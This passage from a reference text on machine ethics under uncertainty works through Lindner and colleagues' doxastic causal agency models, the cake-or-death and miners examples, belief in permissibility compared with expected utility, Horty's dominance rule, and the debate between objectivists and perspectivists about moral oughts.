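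In an earlier evaluation of the method, the language model generated code successfully in 82.2% of cases, which Zhong and colleagues call promising but not exceptional. Users have to check the code, so they need to understand planning languages.

Assigning costs to actions avoids the problem of healed harm, because the cost of breaking someone's arm remains even if the robot sets the arm later. But a cost doesn't prohibit an action, so the planner will choose the plan that breaks the arm if every other plan has a higher total cost. Adding up costs also doesn't test whether a harm would have happened anyway or whether it was a means to the goal (this reference's own comparison).

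In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) judge the same plan by several moral theories and use a ranking when the theories disagree. They object that the methods of Lindner and colleagues assume the result of every action is certain. In their test case, a diabetic man has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's, but he doesn't know whether she will need it.

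## Uncertainty about outcomes and values

The diabetic man who might steal his neighbour's insulin can't directly apply any of the basic rules, because in a causal agency model every outcome and utility is assumed to be known.

Lindner and colleagues drop this assumption in their *doxastic* causal agency model ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). It is a pair (B, π), where B is a set of ordinary causal agency models and π is a probability distribution over them. π(M) is the agent's degree of belief that M is the correct model. The models in B can differ in their utilities, equations or intentions, but Lindner and colleagues vary only the utilities and leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

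### Cake or death

One example is a problem that Stuart Armstrong introduced. A robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, but it doesn't know whether deaths are good or bad, or whether cakes are, which gives four models. M1 is the one in which the Pareto principle permits the robot to kill the three people because the cake is unwanted.

| Model | Utility of three deaths | Utility of a cake | Initial belief | After praise for a cake | After disapproval of a death |
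|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −3 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| M2 | −3 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| M3 | +3 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| M4 | +3 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot learns by watching people praise things or express disapproval of them. Lindner and colleagues assume that the robot observes praise for something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 otherwise, and disapproval with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 otherwise. After each observation, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each model by the probability of the observation in that model, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

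The robot first sees someone praise a cake. Cakes are good in M2 and M4, so the robot multiplies its belief in each by 0.8 and gets 0.2. It multiplies its belief in each of the other two models by 0.2 and gets 0.05. The four numbers add up to 0.5, so the robot divides each by 0.5 and gets 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40.

Next, the robot sees someone disapprove of a death. Deaths are bad in M1 and M2, so the products are now 0.08, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.08. These also add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives final beliefs of 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16.

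Lindner and colleagues mention that we could add models in which cakes or deaths have a utility of 0. Oddly, their probabilities would then make mixed reactions count as evidence against neutrality. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that cakes are good, bad or neutral, and sees one person praise a cake and another disapprove of one. The products of the likelihoods for good, bad and neutral are in the ratio 0.16 to 0.16 to 0.04, so the robot's belief that cakes are neutral falls from 1/3 to 1/9 (this reference's own calculation). That makes sense if people say nothing about neutral things, but not if mixed reactions are a sign of neutrality.

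### Belief in permissibility

To get from beliefs about values to a judgment about actions, Lindner and colleagues define the *belief in permissibility* of an action a under a principle p. It is the total probability of the models in which p permits a:

belPerm(a, p) = Σ π(M), summed over the models M in which p permits a

The table shows this belief at the start, after the first observation and after the second.

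| Principle | Baking the cake | Killing the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.36 |

After both observations, the belief is higher for baking under all three principles. The praise for the cake changes nothing under the utilitarian principle. The deaths have three times the utility of the cake, so which action has the higher total depends only on whether deaths are good. Lindner and colleagues conclude that utilitarians should find the first observation less informative than other people do, and suggest testing this prediction.

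The robot's beliefs that each of the two actions is permissible need not add up to 1. Under the Pareto principle they end at 0.96 and 0.36, because the principle permits both actions in M1 and M4. Double effect forbids both actions in M1, where neither has a good consequence to intend, so the robot ends with a 0.16 belief that neither action is permissible.

### A measure that ignores the stakes

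Lindner and colleagues introduce belief in permissibility as a measure of how sure the robot is that an action is permissible. They do not tell the robot to choose the action with the highest belief, which would be a dangerous rule. Suppose an act has a utility of +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, while the alternative has a certain utility of 0 (this reference's own example). The utilitarian principle permits the act in the model where its utility is +1 and forbids it where its utility is −100, so the belief in its permissibility is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the alternative. The rule would therefore select the act despite the 0.1 probability of a much larger loss.

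The act's *expected utility*, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. If the possible loss were a million instead of 100, the expected utility would be far lower, but the belief in permissibility would still be 0.9. That belief measures the probability that the act is the better option, not how much worse it could turn out.

### The miners

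An act can also be the sensible choice when the agent is certain that some other act is better. The standard example goes back to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* and became widely known through Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010). In their version, which *The miners paradox* reproduces, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and we don't know which. Flood water is coming, and we have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten live if we block the miners' shaft, and all ten drown if we block the other. If we block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

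This is uncertainty about causes, so the two models need different equations. The translation and calculations are original to this reference. Let a1 mean that we block A, and let a2 mean that we block B. Let c1 be the death of the lowest miner, with a utility of −1, and let c2 be the deaths of the other nine, with a utility of −9.

- If the miners are in A: c1 := ¬a1 and c2 := a2
- If the miners are in B: c1 := ¬a2 and c2 := a1

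With a probability of 0.5 for each model, the utilitarian principle gives these results:

| Option | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Belief in permissibility | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Both models have a better option than blocking neither shaft, so the degree of belief that blocking neither is permissible is 0. Yet it saves nine people for certain, while guessing which shaft to block saves five on average. The Pareto principle gives the same three degrees of belief, because in each model, blocking the correct shaft dominates blocking neither.

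Under the do-no-harm principle, the degree of belief that blocking neither shaft is permissible is 1, because refraining never causes anything in this format. But it would also be 1 if all ten miners drowned when neither shaft was blocked, so the principle gives the sensible verdict here by accident.

### Expected utility and what it needs

The usual repair is to take the average over the models before comparing the options. For each option, we multiply its total utility in each model by the probability of that model and add up the results:

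EU(a) = Σ π(M) · u_M(a), summed over all models M in B

An option is permissible if and only if no alternative has a higher expected utility. This rule requires us to block neither shaft and forbids the gamble worth −9.1.

In the cake example, both actions start with an expected utility of 0. The praise for the cake raises baking to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and leaves killing at 0, which is enough to forbid killing. The second observation lowers killing to −1.8 (again this reference's own calculation). The prediction that utilitarians learn little from the praise therefore applies only to those who consider which act is probably best and ignore how much better it is.

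Expected utility requires more information than the basic rules do, starting with a probability for each model. Those probabilities can be badly wrong. The robot's belief that deaths are good began at 0.5 and is now 0.2. If it saw two people praise a death, perhaps as a joke, this belief would rise to 0.8. Killing would then have an expected utility of 1.8, three times that of baking, so the robot would be required to kill.

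The utilities in different models must also share a scale. Suppose we multiply every utility by 100 only in M3, the model in which deaths are good and cakes are bad. With the final beliefs from the table, killing then has an expected utility of 10.08 and baking −3.36, although M3 has a probability of only 0.04. The multiplication doesn't change the verdict in any model or any belief in permissibility. Observing praise and disapproval therefore can't settle how much is at stake if deaths are good compared with if they are bad, so someone has to decide this.

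Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the problem of scale, because their agent has a single utility function and is uncertain only about the facts. In Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, both facts and values can vary. Their proposed framework averages over the circumstances c and over ethical priorities e, such as pedestrian safety, whose weight depends on the circumstances:

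U(a) = Σ P(c) · P(e | c) · u(a | c, e), summed over all pairs of c and e

The probabilities of the circumstances have to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one circumstance holds. But two of Upreti and colleagues' examples, that a patient is in critical condition and that the patient has a history of heart disease, can both be true. A modeller would first have to combine such factors into complete situations, like the models in B.

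There is also disagreement about whether rational agents must maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that they may give extra weight to bad results. In her theory, a gamble with two possible results is worth

worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result),

where p is the probability of the better result and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only four miners (this reference's own variation). Expected utility then favours guessing, by 5 to 4. For a cautious agent with r(p) = p², guessing is worth only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the agent blocks neither. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs reply that only agents who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak rejects their arguments but grants that they bring out some costs of her theory.

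The economist Charles Manski allows even more. He argues that an agent wants a reasonable choice from the options it actually has, and need not care whether it would choose consistently from other sets. On his view, any rule is rational if it respects weak and stochastic dominance. One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. It stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some. Blocking neither shaft has the better chance of saving at least nine miners, but guessing has the better chance of saving ten. Neither option dominates the other, so Manski's standard does not exclude a rule that requires guessing.

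### Horty's rule for agents without probabilities

Dominance is especially useful to an agent who has no probabilities. John Horty, whose logic of agency is one source of the causal agency model, based his account of obligation on dominance. In *Agency and obligation* (1996), he describes the dominance ordering as adapted from decision theory's study of choice under uncertainty.

Bartha's (2002) review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* explains the problem the book solves. A gambler can keep $5 or bet it, double or nothing, on a coin toss. In many earlier logics of obligation, something ought to be so if it is true in all the best possible worlds. The best world for the gambler is the one in which they bet and end up with $10. These logics therefore imply that the gambler ought to bet, whatever the odds, even though they can choose only whether to bet and not whether they win.

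Horty's rule compares actions instead of worlds. It divides the possibilities into *states*, circumstances that the agent's choice does not affect. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Roughly, an agent ought to bring something about if every action that fails to guarantee it is dominated by one that does. With a finite list of options, every undominated action is therefore permissible. Betting is better than not betting if the coin lands heads and worse if it lands tails, so neither action dominates the other and the gambler may do either.

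Dominance reasoning requires the states to be independent of the action. Suppose a student uses "I pass" and "I fail" as the states (this reference's own example). Not studying saves effort in both states, so it dominates studying, but only because the student has ignored how studying affects the chance of passing.

We also have to decide which states to compare. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses three puzzles by Horty in which a coin is already lying on a table, hidden from the agent. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ in what the agent gets for not betting.

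If we judge actions only by the actual state, a correct bet, which pays €10, is better than a sure €5. This is true whichever side of the coin is up, so the agent knows that it ought to bet, even though it could end up with nothing. If not betting pays €10, the agent should clearly not bet, but the rule doesn't require this, because a correct bet pays the same. If not betting pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win but doesn't know which bet will win.

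Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call these verdicts *objective* oughts and add *subjective* ones, which are based on comparing actions across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. The verdicts in the last column were worked out for this reference report.

| Payment for not betting | What the agent knows it objectively ought to do | What it may do subjectively |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Bet | Bet on either side, or not bet |
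| €10 | Nothing about whether to bet | Not bet |
| €0 | Bet and win | Bet on either side |

The miners case has the same structure as the first puzzle, with a guaranteed nine instead of a guaranteed five. If we treat the two possible locations as states, no option dominates another, and Horty's rule permits all three. That is better than a belief of 0 in the permissibility of blocking neither shaft, but the rule also permits guessing which shaft to block, and would do so even if blocking neither saved 9,999 of 10,000 miners. It also permits the gamble worth −9.1. In the cake example, no amount of evidence would make the rule forbid the killing as long as the models in which deaths are good remain possible.

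Bartha also objects that in the gambling example, every outcome is equally good if the bookmaker's money matters as much as the gambler's. He suggests a better example for a utilitarian, in which someone must allow or ban research that could produce cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. Here too, neither option dominates, so the research is permissible however likely the disaster is.

Sometimes an agent can rule out states without using probabilities. In Horty's framework the states are other people's choices, and *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (Bentzen 2011) generalises the rule to agents who can trust one another. It draws on game theory, where a player may assume that other players choose rationally. To take an example that isn't from the paper, suppose a driver has a green light. Driving on is worth 10 if the other car stops and −100 if it doesn't, and waiting is worth 0. Dominance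 permits both. If the driver can trust the other driver to stop, only that state is left, and the driver ought to drive on.

### Do the facts or the evidence settle what is permissible?

In the miners case, the utilitarian principle forbids leaving both shafts open, whichever model is correct, while expected utility requires leaving both open. Philosophers disagree about which of these is a verdict on what we ought to do. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* illustrates the disagreement with a case in which a drug will cure a patient, but all the doctor's evidence suggests that it will kill him. *Objectivists* hold that the facts determine what the doctor ought to do, so she ought to give him the drug. *Perspectivists* hold that it depends on her perspective, so she ought not to. Perspectivists disagree about whether a perspective consists of evidence, justified beliefs or knowledge.

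Frank Jackson's drug case, published in 1991, is an influential argument for perspectivism. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. She knows that A is not the best drug, yet it is plainly the one she ought to prescribe. Jackson concluded that the "ought" that guides action depends on expected value, calculated with the agent's own probabilities.

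If an objectivist replies that the doctor doesn't know what she ought to do, and that prescribing A is a sensible way to act in ignorance, they need a second standard for what is sensible, and the doctor actually uses that second standard.

Advice gives us a reason to think that what we ought to do depends on the facts rather than on our evidence. Suppose that someone who knows the miners are in shaft A tells us, "You ought to block A." The adviser seems to be correcting our view that we ought to block neither shaft. But if "ought" referred only to our own evidence, we would have been right and the adviser wrong. MacFarlane and Kolodny, in *What You Ought to Believe*, find the same difficulty with beliefs. If one person has seen that a coin landed heads and another hasn't, the first can advise the second to believe that it landed heads. A rule that lets people believe only what they have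 justification for is too subjective to explain this advice.

For Kolodny and MacFarlane, the miners also pose a problem for logic. The following argument seems valid:

1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. Therefore, we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

All three premises seem true, but we ought to block neither. An objectivist accepts the conclusion and denies that we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane instead give up *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". In their view, what we ought to do depends on a body of information. Supposing that the miners are in A adds this to the information, but the mere fact that they are in A does not.

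A doxastic model (this reference's own translation) shows the difference between the miners being in A and our learning that they are. If we learn that they are in A, π becomes 1 for the model in which they are there, and blocking A has the highest expected utility. If they are in A but we don't know it, π is still 0.5 for each model, and blocking neither has the highest expected utility.

Contextualists try to keep both the evidence and ordinary logic by saying that the adviser's "ought" refers to more information than ours does, so the two claims don't contradict each other. We should still take the advice, because our aim was to save the miners, not to be right about our own evidence.

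Objectivists also have to explain why it can be right to look for more information. *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) criticises the idea that what we objectively ought to do depends on what we would do if we knew everything. A person who knew everything would have nothing to learn, so the idea implies that nobody ought to try to learn anything. Suppose, using this reference's own numbers, that we could find out where the miners are before blocking a shaft, but that doing so would reduce the value of the outcome by a tenth of a life. Checking first is then worth 9.9, compared with 9 for blocking neither shaft and 5 for guessing, so maximising expected utility requires us to check. But in each model, blocking the right shaft immediately is worth 10, so the utilitarian principle, applied to the facts, forbids us to check.
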